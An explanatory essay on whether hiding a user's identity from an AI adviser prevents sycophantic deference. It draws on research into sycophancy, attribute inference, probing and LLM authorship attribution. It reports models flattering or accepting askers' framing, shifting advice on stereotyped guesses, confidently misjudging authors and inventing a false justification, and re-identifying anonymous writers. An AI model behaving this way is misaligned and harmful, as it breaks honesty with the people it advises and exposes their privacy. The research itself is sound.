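# Why blinding an AI adviser fails when the question, the writing or the memory reveals the asker

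## What blinding an AI adviser means, and what it hides

Blinding an AI adviser means hiding from the model who is asking, what rank they hold and what they already think. The model is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini, which generates its reply from the text it receives. These models often tell people what they seem to want to hear, and national leaders already get a lot of that from other people. Blinding is an attractive remedy because it requires changing only the input. It can work only to the extent that the input no longer reveals who is asking.

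Suppose a prime minister, Ingrid Dahl, has a coalition that is breaking up two years before the next scheduled election. She writes to an AI assistant, "Ingrid Dahl here. I'm inclined to call an early election this spring. Should I?" The reply praises her timing, lists several advantages and leaves the risks to the last paragraph. Her staff then resend the question through a system that removes her name and account details. The model now receives, "I'm inclined to call an early election this spring. Should I?" Hardly anyone else in the country could call an election, so the message still suggests who wrote it, and "I'm inclined to" still shows which answer she wants.

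Dahl is made up, but heads of government do consult these systems. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often uses ChatGPT and the French assistant Le Chat, if only for a second opinion, according to Euronews' *لم نصوت لتشات جي بي تي* (2025). Donald Trump told reporters that he uses AI but declined to say how, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026).

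### Sycophancy, deference and legitimate tailoring

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user when the facts or the merits call for correction or dissent. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a three-part test: the user gives some sign of a belief, preference or self-image, the response moves towards it, and independent judgment suffers as a result. Warmth and honest agreement don't meet the test. If a spring election is a good idea, a model that tells Dahl so isn't being sycophantic.

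Nobody can check advice about an early election against an answer key. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual tests for sycophancy compare a model's answer with a known truth, so they work only when the user states a belief that someone can check. For advice, it uses a wider definition, the excessive preservation of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's word for the self-image a person tries to keep up in company. One way to preserve face is to accept the framing of a question. On about 3,000 open-ended personal questions, eight models accepted the asker's framing in 90% of replies on average, against 60% for human respondents. Those models are older and the questions were about private life, so the figures don't carry over to Dahl. But a reply to her that weighs April against May would also accept the asker's framing, because it assumes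 that there should be an election.

Deference is the part of sycophancy that depends on who the asker is, or who the model thinks the asker is. An assistant that calls everybody's plan brilliant is sycophantic but not deferential. Ordinary usage doesn't separate the two. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, collected definitions from five online dictionaries, and four mention praise or flattery of powerful or important people. So "deference to authority" was one of the nine facets they started from, but their final scale has only three factors: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. They built it from people's ratings of single conversations. Someone reading one conversation can spot fawning, but to detect deference they would have to compare it with how the assistant treats a less important person.

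The word has a rival use. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure what they call "epistemic deference", by which they mean yielding to the user's opinion, whatever the user's status. They wrote prompts that lean for or against each of 349 factual propositions, had other models judge how much support each prompt $v$ and each reply $c$ expresses, as probabilities, and fitted a line for each proposition:

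$$\text{logit}(c) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(v) + \epsilon$$

The Pander Score is the average slope $\beta$ times 100. At zero, the reply doesn't track the user's stance. The flagship models in August 2026 scored from about zero (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2) in conversation. At a score of 28, a reply that started at 50% moves to about 64% when the user goes from neutral to 88% sure. Deference, as used here, would be a further effect, such as a steeper slope for a prime minister than for a student who expresses the same view equally firmly. The Pander Score doesn't measure this because the prompts vary the user's attitude but not their rank.

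Some differences between askers ought to change the answer. A prime minister who can bring about an election on her own authority needs different advice from one who must first lose a confidence vote, and for an opposition leader the useful advice is how to force one. This is legitimate tailoring: the asker's legal powers or constraints change what the right answer is. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, offer a rule that separates it from deference. People who are alike for the task at hand should get like treatment. Formally, they choose a distance $d(x,y)$ that records how much two people differ in ways that matter to the task, and require

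$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y)$$

where $M(x)$ is the distribution of outcomes for person $x$ and $D$ measures how far apart two such distributions are. Dahl's constitutional powers and her coalition agreement belong in $d$. Her fame does not, and neither does her ability to make life hard for the company that built the assistant.

Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying any particular $d$ is among the hardest parts of their framework, and it is hard here too. Suppose Dahl writes that her coalition partner plans to walk out in March. That claim is better evidence from a prime minister than from a stranger, so a model is right to give it more weight. Botas and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing propositions on which users are unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, but Dahl probably does know more than the model about an early election. Writing the relevant facts into the question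 ("the head of government can dissolve parliament without a vote") would preserve them without her name, but each added fact also narrows down who could be asking.

### What a blind can take out

Identity, rank and stated opinion are separate pieces of text, and a filter can remove any one of them and leave the other two:

- "A prime minister who favours an early election asks whether to call one" hides only her identity.
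- "Ingrid Dahl favours an early election and asks whether there should be one" hides only her rank.
- "The prime minister, Ingrid Dahl, asks whether to call an early election" hides only her opinion.

A name and a rank are harder to separate in practice than in theory, because a model trained on text that names a real prime minister can infer the rank from the name. The mayor of a small town, whom the training data may never mention, could sign her question without revealing her office.

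An asker's opinions are harder to remove from a question than a name because they are part of the wording. South Korean politicians argued publicly about this in October 2026. President Lee Jae Myung posted an answer on X, under the heading "I asked Gemini", that rejected the view that the heads of two new investigation and prosecution agencies should stay out of cabinet meetings. Opposition politicians put their own questions to Gemini and got answers they could use against him, according to The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026). One of them, Na Kyung-won, accused Lee of obtaining "a biased answer through a biased question". *李在明稱「我問過Gemini」作施政答辯* (2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reproduces Lee's post in full. The post contains the answer but not the question, so outsiders can't tell whether his wording, his office or neither shaped the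 answer. The law the answer cites is the same whoever asks, which leaves no room for tailoring. The rival answers don't prove sycophancy either, because one opponent had asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality, and a president can have the legal power to do something that looks bad. But if Na was right about the question, deleting Lee's name would not have removed the bias.

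A request can also carry an opinion without stating one. "Draft the speech announcing the spring election" contains no view that a filter could delete, but it assumes the decision has been made. Botas and colleagues gave models instructions like this in place of conversational questions, keeping only cases where a model clearly should question the premise. All 18 models went along with the premise more readily. Claude Fable 5's score rose from about zero to 19, and the flagship models as a group scored between 17 and 70.

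The message is only part of what reaches the model. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) note that recent models accept more than a million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one), that chatbots condense past conversations into stored memories, and that Gemini can draw on a user's entire web search history. Products differ in which of these they use. The table assumes a simple blind, a filter that removes the account record and deletes the asker's name and title from the message.

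| What the model may receive | What it could contain in Dahl's case | After a simple blind |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | "You assist staff in the prime minister's office" | Stays |
| Account data | Name, e-mail address, location | Goes |
| Memory (facts or summaries from earlier conversations) | "User leads a three-party coalition" | Stays, unless someone switches it off |
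| Linked services, such as search history | Searches for her own poll ratings | Stays |
| Attached files | A polling memo on party letterhead | Stays |
| The message | Name and title | Goes |
| The message | Subject, style, stated opinion | Stays |

Most of the items in the table remain after this kind of blinding. A partial blind like this removes explicit statements of the asker's identity, rank or opinion but leaves cues from which the model can guess them. A cue is anything in the input that makes one asker more likely than another. An operator can remove more cues by switching off memory and retyping the files, but can't remove the question itself, which is the last row of the table.

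### Two standards of success

If Dahl's staff say that the blind worked, they could mean that the model cannot identify the asker from what is left (concealment) or that its advice does not change with the asker (invariance).

Write $A$ for the asker, $X$ for the input after filtering and $\hat{Y}$ for the advice. Concealment in its strict form is $P(A \mid X) = P(A)$. Reading the input leaves the odds on every possible asker where they were. For invariance the closest formal model is a criterion that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, wrote for automated decisions about loans, insurance and the like. Applied to Dahl, it requires that for every possible piece of advice $y$

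$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{\text{Dahl}} = y \mid \text{her question}) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{\text{other}} = y \mid \text{her question})$$

$\hat{Y}_{\text{Dahl}}$ is the advice Dahl gets, and $\hat{Y}_{\text{other}}$ is the advice someone else would have got in her place. The method has three steps. The first is to infer the background facts from the question as Dahl actually sent it. These are the facts that the asker's identity does not cause, such as the state of the polls. The second is to put someone else in her place and change everything that follows from her identity, including the phrasing and the attached files. The third is to compare the two distributions of advice, which should match. The substitute must have the same legal powers at stake, as an aide asking on Dahl's behalf would, so that legitimate tailoring is still allowed. The comparison has to be between distributions because a chatbot can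 answer the same question differently on two occasions, as Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler of the Carnegie Endowment observe in an analysis that The Korea Times cites.

It also matters which part of the reply changes with the asker. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes substantive sycophancy, where the model's judgment shifts, from social sycophancy, which need not affect the judgment. Dahl loses little if she gets a more courteous reply than her aide, as long as it makes the same recommendation and gives the same risks the same weight.

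Strict concealment would guarantee invariance, since advice can't depend on something that has left no trace in the input. But invariance doesn't require concealment, because a model might see Dahl's name and still give the advice it would give anyone. Jain and colleagues gave models either two weeks of a real user's conversations or a memory profile of the user, then asked for personal advice. Several models became more agreeable, but GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. That result only suggests that a model could treat Dahl like anyone else, because the 38 users were American college students and a null result in a sample of that size doesn't establish that the effect is zero.

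Concealment guarantees much less if it means only that the model fails to name the asker when asked. A clipped, commanding style might push the reply towards agreement without the model forming any guess about the writer. Replies can also shift when the input contains nothing about the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after synthetic conversations that belonged to none of the participants. Any asker would get the same shift, so it isn't deference, but a careless comparison of replies with and without memory would count it as deference. On political explanations, Jain and colleagues found that replies leaned further towards a participant's views only where the model could infer those views accurately, so concealment would have been enough there.

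Dahl needs invariance. Concealment is one way of getting it.

### Fairness through unawareness

Researchers on algorithmic fairness had already met the same problem. A lender that wants its software to ignore race can delete the race column from the data. Kusner and colleagues call this "fairness through unawareness", which counts an algorithm as fair so long as it makes no explicit use of the protected attribute. Dwork and colleagues had earlier called it "fairness through blindness" and pointed out that it fails when other variables encode the deleted one. In their Facebook example, deleting the fields for a user's sex and the sex they are interested in would almost certainly not hide that a man is gay, because an informal study had already predicted this from the sexual preferences of his male friends. They add that such "redundant encodings" can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody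 has recognised them as encodings. Similarly, a style of writing might sway an adviser that could not name the writer.

Kusner and colleagues use the example of a car insurer to show that deleting an attribute can create bias. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one ethnic group like red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a made-up numerical example, let $A$ be 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, with half the drivers in each, so that $A$ has variance 0.25. Let aggression $U$ be independent of $A$, with the same variance. Taste for red is $X = A + U$ and accident risk is $Y = U$. An insurer that deletes $A$ and fits a line from $X$ to $Y$ gets a slope of $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$. The group's average $X$ is one unit higher, so the insurer charges its members for half a unit more risk than other drivers on average, although their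 average risk is the same. An insurer that keeps $A$ can compute $Y = X - A$ exactly and remove this surcharge, so in this case using the attribute treats the groups more equally than hiding it.

Dahl's position is in one respect worse than the red-car owner's. The insurer deletes the column before fitting its model, so the model has to learn the stand-in from the remaining data. A language model finishes training before any filter is applied to the question, and its training text includes a great deal about prime ministers, early elections and how people address the powerful.

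Kusner and colleagues also prove that a predictor is safe if it uses only inputs that the protected attribute does not influence. The proof applies to Dahl's assistant as well as to an insurer, but her question gives the assistant almost no such inputs. The subject comes from her office, the phrasing reflects her habits, the memory contains her past conversations, and her staff wrote the files.

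## What a model can infer about a writer it has not been told about

Deleting Dahl's name and title does not stop a model from working out that a senior politician is writing. A model that softens its advice out of deference to ministers can do so without knowing which minister is writing. Attribute inference means working out a trait of the writer, such as occupation, age or politics, from text that does not state it. Identifying the individual is a separate and usually harder task.

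### How weak cues combine

A few phrases reveal a trait almost by themselves. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes a commenter who complains about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. Most cues are weaker. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) mentions part-time work, rent pressure, university deadlines and repeated budgeting, which mean little individually but together suggest a writer's age and income. Habits of style, such as formality and hedging, can provide further evidence.

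Khan and colleagues also traced each guess to the posts behind it. In real Reddit histories, their program cited a median of 2.6% of a user's posts for a guess about age and 3.1% for one about sex. A model given only those posts recovered the trait 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts. With the whole history, the figure was about 85%, so a good deal of the signal was in posts the program had not cited.

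Now suppose Dahl asks for help with something that people in many jobs need, a shorter speech:

"Cut these remarks to three minutes. The permanent secretary wants the pensions line back in, but I'm answering questions in the chamber at two and my own backbenchers will pounce on it."

The writer states neither her occupation nor her rank. A permanent secretary is a ministry's top civil servant, so she deals with a ministry at its highest level. The chamber is presumably a parliament's, where ordinary members ask the questions at question time and ministers answer them. Backbenchers are members without a government post, and hardly anyone outside a party's leadership would call them "my own". She is probably a politician, and probably a minister or above.

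Bayes' rule describes how such cues add up. Let $R$ mean that the writer is a minister, and let $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ be the three cues in order. Then

$$\frac{P(R \mid c_1,c_2,c_3)}{P(\neg R \mid c_1,c_2,c_3)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\neg R)} \times \frac{P(c_1 \mid R)}{P(c_1 \mid \neg R)} \times \frac{P(c_2 \mid R,c_1)}{P(c_2 \mid \neg R,c_1)} \times \frac{P(c_3 \mid R,c_1,c_2)}{P(c_3 \mid \neg R,c_1,c_2)}$$

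To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that for every minister who asks an assistant to shorten a speech, 10,000 other people do. If ministers are 500 times as likely as the others to mention a permanent secretary, that mention raises the odds that the writer is a minister to 1 to 20, or about 5%. If ministers are also 200 times as likely to mention answering questions in the chamber, the odds become 10 to 1, or 91%. A mention of backbenchers, even if it is only 5 times as likely from a minister, raises them to 50 to 1, or 98%. The second and third factors have to allow for the earlier cues, because someone who mentions a permanent secretary is already more likely than most people to mention backbenchers. Treating the cues as independent would count some of the evidence twice.

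A language model does not have to do this calculation explicitly. In its training text, these phrases appear together mostly in what politicians say or in writing about them, and the model learns such associations as it learns to predict text.

### Guessing on request

Most measurements of attribute inference come from asking a model directly. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reproduces one such prompt, adapted from Staab and colleagues. In it, the model plays an expert investigator in a guessing game and has to reason through the text before giving its three best guesses.

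In 2023, Staab and colleagues tested how well nine models could infer personal details from people's writing. They took 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and labelled them by hand for age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess for 85.5% of the labels and a correct answer among its top three guesses for 95.2%. Its accuracy ranged from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income, and was 71.6% for occupation.

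It is easy to read too much into those percentages. The researchers scored only traits that they could identify themselves and felt quite certain about, which left 1,066 labels. Eight traits for each of 520 people would make 4,160, so the test covers about a quarter of what a model might have tried to guess. The comments also came from forums that the researchers had picked as likely to contain personal details. The evidence is even thinner for occupation, which had 79 labels before the researchers dropped the uncertain ones. They had rated 45 of those 79 as the easiest kind to find.

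The same study tested GPT-4 on text that had been through a commercial anonymization tool from Microsoft. The tool deleted every location, organisation, date, age, number and person it detected, including types of person such as "husband". GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, which is still high for text with the place names taken out. Across the traits the tool covered, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest labels, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest. The tool worked much better on traits people had more or less stated than on traits a reader had to infer.

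Such a tool would probably delete "permanent secretary", "backbenchers" and the times from Dahl's message. The remaining text would still reveal that the writer is answering questions in the chamber.

### What has changed with newer models

Staab and colleagues kept the Reddit profiles from their 2023 test private to protect the people in them, so outsiders can't simply rerun the test on this year's models. Researchers have built substitutes, and the results depend heavily on whether real people wrote the text.

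Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play 240 users, with profiles from an American health survey and instructions to treat personal information as private. GPT-5.4 then read each conversation and tried to infer 21 attributes of the user. It offered guesses for 43% of the attributes, and its first guess was right for 76.5% of those. It guessed an occupation in 108 conversations and was right in 64.8% of them, so it recovered the occupation of about 29% of all the users. The share may be lower for real users, because the role-played users revealed their occupations more often than clients did in real counselling transcripts.

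Inferring traits from real conversations has so far been much harder. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries who reported their own traits. They asked Kimi K2.6, a large recent model, to guess seven of those traits from a single conversation, with its extended reasoning switched off. It did better than always guessing the most common group on only two traits, gender and English proficiency. On education it scored 33.0, while always guessing the most common group would have scored 59.7.

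The 2023 test used many comments per person and covered traits a human had already spotted, while the PRISM test used one chat per person and covered every trait the person had reported. Their results therefore don't show that inference has steadily improved since GPT-4. Dahl's message is probably closer to the material in the 2023 test, since few people reveal their education in an ordinary chat as clearly as "my own backbenchers" reveals hers.

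Willingness to guess has changed more clearly, though it varies by developer. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions with no personal content, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked the models to infer who was asking. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 answered almost every time. GPT-5 almost always declined, which was right because the questions contained no evidence about the asker. When models did guess, nearly all of them leaned heavily towards high socioeconomic status and high education. A model with that habit may treat any anonymous asker as high-status. If it also flatters high-status people, it would flatter both Dahl and her aide when blinded.

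### Guessing when nobody asks

The inferences that matter to Dahl are those a model makes without being asked while helping with a speech. Even if the model refuses to name her rank, her rank might still be represented in its internal activity or affect its reply without being mentioned.

Researchers look for such traits with linear probes. As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, $h$. A linear probe is a small separate program that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, producing one total for each possible answer:

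$$s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

For socioeconomic status, the answers $k$ might be "high", "low" and "no information", and the probe picks the one with the largest total. Researchers set the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b_k$ by training the probe on texts whose answers they know. If the probe then does well on new texts, the numbers contain information about the trait in an easily readable form, though the model may not use that information in its reply.

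Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, used probes to test whether stereotyped interests change what a model infers about its user. They built 14,000 conversations from templates that covered 13 groups across age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. The simulated user opened with either a plain greeting or a statement about themselves, such as that they were 16 years old. The user then made six rounds of requests for advice, each about a food, a drink, a hobby or a character trait. Some of these items were neutral, like bread, and others matched a stereotype, like miso soup for Asian users, beer for men, or being lazy for people of low socioeconomic status. In one set of conversations, the stereotypes contradicted what the user had said at the start.

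The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, all small open models. They trained their probes only on the opening introductions and included "no information" as a possible answer. To take a reading, they temporarily added a sentence beginning "I think the race of this user is" (or the age, and so on) and recorded the model's internal numbers at that point. They also measured how improbable each group's name was as the model's next word. Finally, they asked the model direct questions ("What is my race?") and indirect ones, such as a request for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture.

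When the user had not revealed their identity, stereotyped items changed the probe readings a great deal. The probe on Gemma classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian items, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. On Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. When asked directly, however, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Indirect questions revealed more. After one conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama described the user's cultural festival as having Korean street food and K-pop.

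Stating their identity helped users to be identified correctly, but not always. When the conversation stayed on neutral topics, the probes on Llama still recovered the stated group more than 90% of the time after six rounds, while on OLMo accuracy for age fell to 67%. When the conversation contained stereotypes that contradicted the stated group, the probes sometimes detected the stereotyped group instead. For users who had told Gemma they were white or non-binary, and for users whose interests were stereotypically Asian or Hispanic, the probe detected the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of cases and the stated one in only 24% to 39%. Llama was less affected, but its probe still gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. An extra 7.8% to 26.3% of Gemma's answers to indirect questions also mentioned the stereotyped gender. The same probes can help to counteract the model's guess, though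 they worked better for restoring a stated identity than for removing identity altogether.

This study didn't test whether rank behaves like gender here, but if it does, a false label would do little to hide Dahl's rank. Her staff could open with "I'm a junior researcher", and six questions about whips and cabinet rows might still reveal it.

The added sentence partly prompts these readings, because it calls for a race or an age, and nobody can write about "my culture" without picking one. A more general problem is that probes may be detecting words rather than the model's picture of a person. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes to read age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat-13B, as evidence that the model keeps an internal picture of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that a simple classifier could do almost exactly as well from the wording of those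 conversations alone, scoring 0.98 for age, the same as the probes, and 0.96 for socioeconomic status against their 0.97. *Reading Between the Prompts* partly avoids this objection because its probes had never seen miso soup in training, so they could respond to it only if the model already connected it with the group.

The distinction matters less for blinding than for theories of what goes on inside a model, because wording that sways the reply is a problem either way. Wording can also be a strong signal. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that probes could tell wording associated with men from wording associated with women 98.8% of the time, but could tell the gender of the name signed at the end only 71.7% of the time. Deleting the signature in that experiment would have removed the weaker cue. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that a program given 0.174%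 of a Qwen model's internal state, and none of the text, estimated the ages of 300 synthetic authors with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the middle age.

### From the guess to the advice

This matters to Dahl only if it changes the advice. In a 2026 study, Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether it does by adding questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of real conversations and comparing three models' answers. Differences between social groups were often statistically significant but small. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged 342 dollars. The gap between individual conversations could reach 20,000 dollars, and the topic was usually the best predictor of these differences. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel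 and lower ones after conversations about job hunting.

Younger people talk about job hunting more often, so they tend to get slightly lower figures, even though the models were poor at inferring age. This is the redundant encoding that Dwork and colleagues warned about. For the same reason, an assistant that has been discussing coalition talks might advise Dahl differently, even if nothing inside it represents "prime minister".

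Political leaning shows a similar effect. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT four opinions typical of Republican or Democratic voters, without naming a party, and then asked eight questions on other subjects. ChatGPT mentioned the economy and local matters more after the Republican opinions, and democracy and global matters more after the Democratic ones. The study was small and relied on the researchers' reading of the replies, and the model may have been responding to the four opinions themselves rather than to an inferred party.

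Models also miss many cues about the writer. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI models, including GPT-5, on questions where the right reply depended on a preference the user had let slip earlier in a long chat history. It reported accuracy of only 37% to 48%.

A wrong guess can change advice as much as a right one. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its author, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. Claude Fable 5 got 94% of its matches right, GPT-5.6 Sol 63%, and DeepSeek V4 23%, below the 33% expected from random guessing. DeepSeek V4 reported average confidence of 88% and attributed the teenager's answer to an adult in 38 of 42 attempts. Lee chose the texts to run against stereotype, and three texts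 can't show how common such errors are, but they do show that a model can take formal writing as a sign of an older author and report high confidence when it is wrong.

A model seems liable to make the same mistake about seniority. A junior aide who writes in the clipped, official style of the prime minister's office might pass for a minister and get softened advice. Dahl, typing in fragments from the back of a car, might pass for a student. She would avoid the deference but might also be told basics she already knows, such as what a coalition is. In a guess test, evaluators ask the model who wrote a blinded question and score its answer against chance. Both errors would count as successes for the blinding unless someone also recorded what the wrong guesses were.

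### Whether anyone has tested rank

These studies mostly cover age, sex, education, income, occupation, location, place of birth and relationship status. Some add ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, mental health or political leaning. RedDust, a much larger dataset of over 300,000 Reddit users, covers similar attributes. According to *SPARC* (2026), it records their age, gender, job, hobbies and family situation.

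These attributes don't include political office or seniority within an occupation. Occupation and socioeconomic status come closest, but both are too coarse. "High status" would describe both Dahl and her dentist. The most exposed user in the study by Wang and colleagues was inferred to be a 43-year-old female medical practitioner, which doesn't reveal whether she was a trainee or ran the hospital.

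The claim that a model can infer Dahl's rank is therefore an extrapolation from results on occupation and class, supported by the plain meaning of what she writes. It could overstate or understate how easily a model can infer her rank. Ministers are so rare that a model should need strong evidence before guessing that a writer is one. But their work also supplies unusually strong evidence, such as a reference to their backbenchers, which very few other people have.

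## Recognising an individual from writing style

If a model recognises Dahl, it doesn't have to infer her rank, because her identity reveals her office. Authorship attribution means identifying who wrote a text, or matching it to other texts by the same person. Its difficulty depends largely on the number of possible authors.

*AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) describes the usual versions of the task. In closed-set attribution, the investigator has a list of suspects that includes the real author. In open-set attribution, the real author may not be on the list. In verification, the investigator has to decide whether a single suspect wrote the text. Open-ended naming is harder than all of these because there is no list, so the model has to produce a name from what it has learned.

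Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, tested whether GPT-4.1 could tell who wrote a news article, with and without a target journalist. They gave it counts of features such as sentence length and punctuation to help it compare texts. With 500 samples of one target journalist's work, it reached an F1 score of 0.827 (F1 combines missed articles and false identifications, and 1 is perfect). With no target, its first guess was right 7.8% of the time when it had a database of journalists' past articles, and never when it didn't. Without the database, it mostly failed before it could compare styles, because the 20 candidates it found included the real author in only 1.2% of cases.

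An assistant set up by Dahl's own office could recognise her relatively easily. The standing instruction "You assist staff in the prime minister's office" narrows the possible writers to perhaps a few dozen people, and Dahl is the best known of them. A public chatbot with no such instruction would have to identify her without that shortlist.

### Style and subject matter

Style is how someone writes regardless of the subject, such as their sentence length, punctuation, spelling, and how often they use small words like "of" and "but". Subject matter is what they write about, including any facts they let slip. The two are hard to separate because people keep writing about the same things. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) argues that someone with a narrow set of interests is easier to identify than someone who ranges widely. It also cites Jacques Savoy's view that a confident attribution needs about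 10,000 words, far more than a typical chatbot question contains.

Wen and colleagues tried to separate writing style from topic by instructing the model to ignore topic. They first showed GPT-4-turbo 50 papers by five machine-learning researchers and asked which ones shared an author with a target paper. Its top pick was right 70% of the time, against 18% for random guessing. When they told it to ignore the topic and look at features such as punctuation, rare words and spelling mistakes, its accuracy was 53%. The drop may reflect the loss of topic information, but they used only ten sets of authors and the results varied a lot between sets. With two authors instead of five, the instruction made no clear difference. We also can't be sure that the model followed the instruction.

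*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and much newer study. One experiment used 34 recent papers on language processing and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who work on each paper's topic. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords, and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When it was given the full text and asked who wrote the paper, it was right 76% of the time. The topic therefore accounts for a good part of the model's success. The further gain from the full text isn't all due to style, because the body of a paper also contains methods, examples and references. Reviewers for scientific journals were easiest to identify when they cited their own work. Claude Fable 5.2 named 80% of those who did and 17% of those who didn't.

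A person with a large public record is easier to name because models learn to recognise people from their writing. Much of a model's training text appears next to the author's name, and learning to predict that text involves learning what the author tends to write. Desai and colleagues found that, on recent Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 named the account behind 2% of comments by people who had not posted in that forum during the previous year, and 69% of those by people with more than 500 posts. On short stories and novel excerpts, it named 4% of authors with no profile on the book-review site Goodreads and every author with more than 10,000 ratings there. All of these texts appeared online after the model's stated knowledge cutoff, so it could not simply have memorised them.

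### Kelsey Piper's test

Kelsey Piper, a journalist, tests new models by pasting in her unpublished drafts and asking who wrote them. In April 2026 she tried this on the new Claude Opus 4.7 and described the results in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument. The first text was 125 words from the opening of a column about watching other countries' political television. Claude identified Piper as the most likely author, while ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different well-known blogger. She then tested texts that were less and less like her usual work.

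| Piper's unpublished text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of a political column, 125 words | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| Progress report on a school student | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | K.J. Parker | No guess reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | No guess reported |

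Claude seems not to have got Piper's name from her account. She had memory switched off, had entered nothing about herself in her settings and used incognito mode. A friend got the same answer when he ran the tests on his own computer, as did Piper when she used the API, the interface programmers use to send text straight to a model. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) adds that she repeated the API test and got her own name each time.

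These checks were worth making because account information can leak into the guess. Desai and colleagues once saw Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, quote the account holder's e-mail address while attributing a text the account holder had written. Leaks can also make the guess wrong. Claude kept naming Alexander and Yglesias to one reader of Piper's article, who then noticed that their settings listed favourite writers. After the reader deleted the list, Claude answered "Kelsey Piper" every time.

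The checks rule out the account as the source, but they don't show that Claude relied on style. Piper concedes that a political column narrows the range of possible authors, and that the topic of her essay, competitive debating, may have been a clue. The models' own explanations don't settle the question either. Claude justified one answer by claiming that effective altruists famously love the film she had reviewed, which she thinks is untrue.

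### Other people's attempts

FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who, like Piper, has published a great deal. Claude identified her from 1,132 words of her unpublished science-fiction novel, and from an even shorter passage of her eulogy for her mother.

Patrick Stevens, who calls himself one of the most minor personalities to have written anything on the internet, reports in *Claude knows who you are* that Opus 4.7 reliably named him from his description of a jiu-jitsu move. He had written the description that same month in a chat with Claude, and he believes that the training data contain at most a few passing comments linking him to the sport. His prompt told Claude that it had identified him before, which hints that the writer is somebody it could know, but that framing alone did not get Claude to name him.

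Stevens also reports that Claude denied knowing who he was when he asked in a separate incognito chat, with his account name set to "Unknown Visitor". Claude had neither his name nor any of his prose at that point, so the denial was probably correct. Dahl's staff would therefore learn nothing by opening a chat with "Do you know who I am?", because the model might be unable to identify her then but able to do so three messages later.

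Other attempts had mixed results. A blogger on LessWrong found that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all recognised him from three recent pieces of writing, including an e-mail. None recognised him from any of four college application drafts he wrote in 2003 (332 to 602 words). He suspects that his style has changed more than Piper's. Another LessWrong user had four successes and four failures, and thought the successes were due to the subject matter.

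The next model, Opus 4.8, seemed to lose the ability to recognise a writer by style. Stevens's follow-up, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, reports that it refused to guess far more often and never named him when it did guess. Readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had suppressed the ability or whether it had faded as a side effect of other training. The difference matters for blinding because a suppressed ability could still affect the advice.

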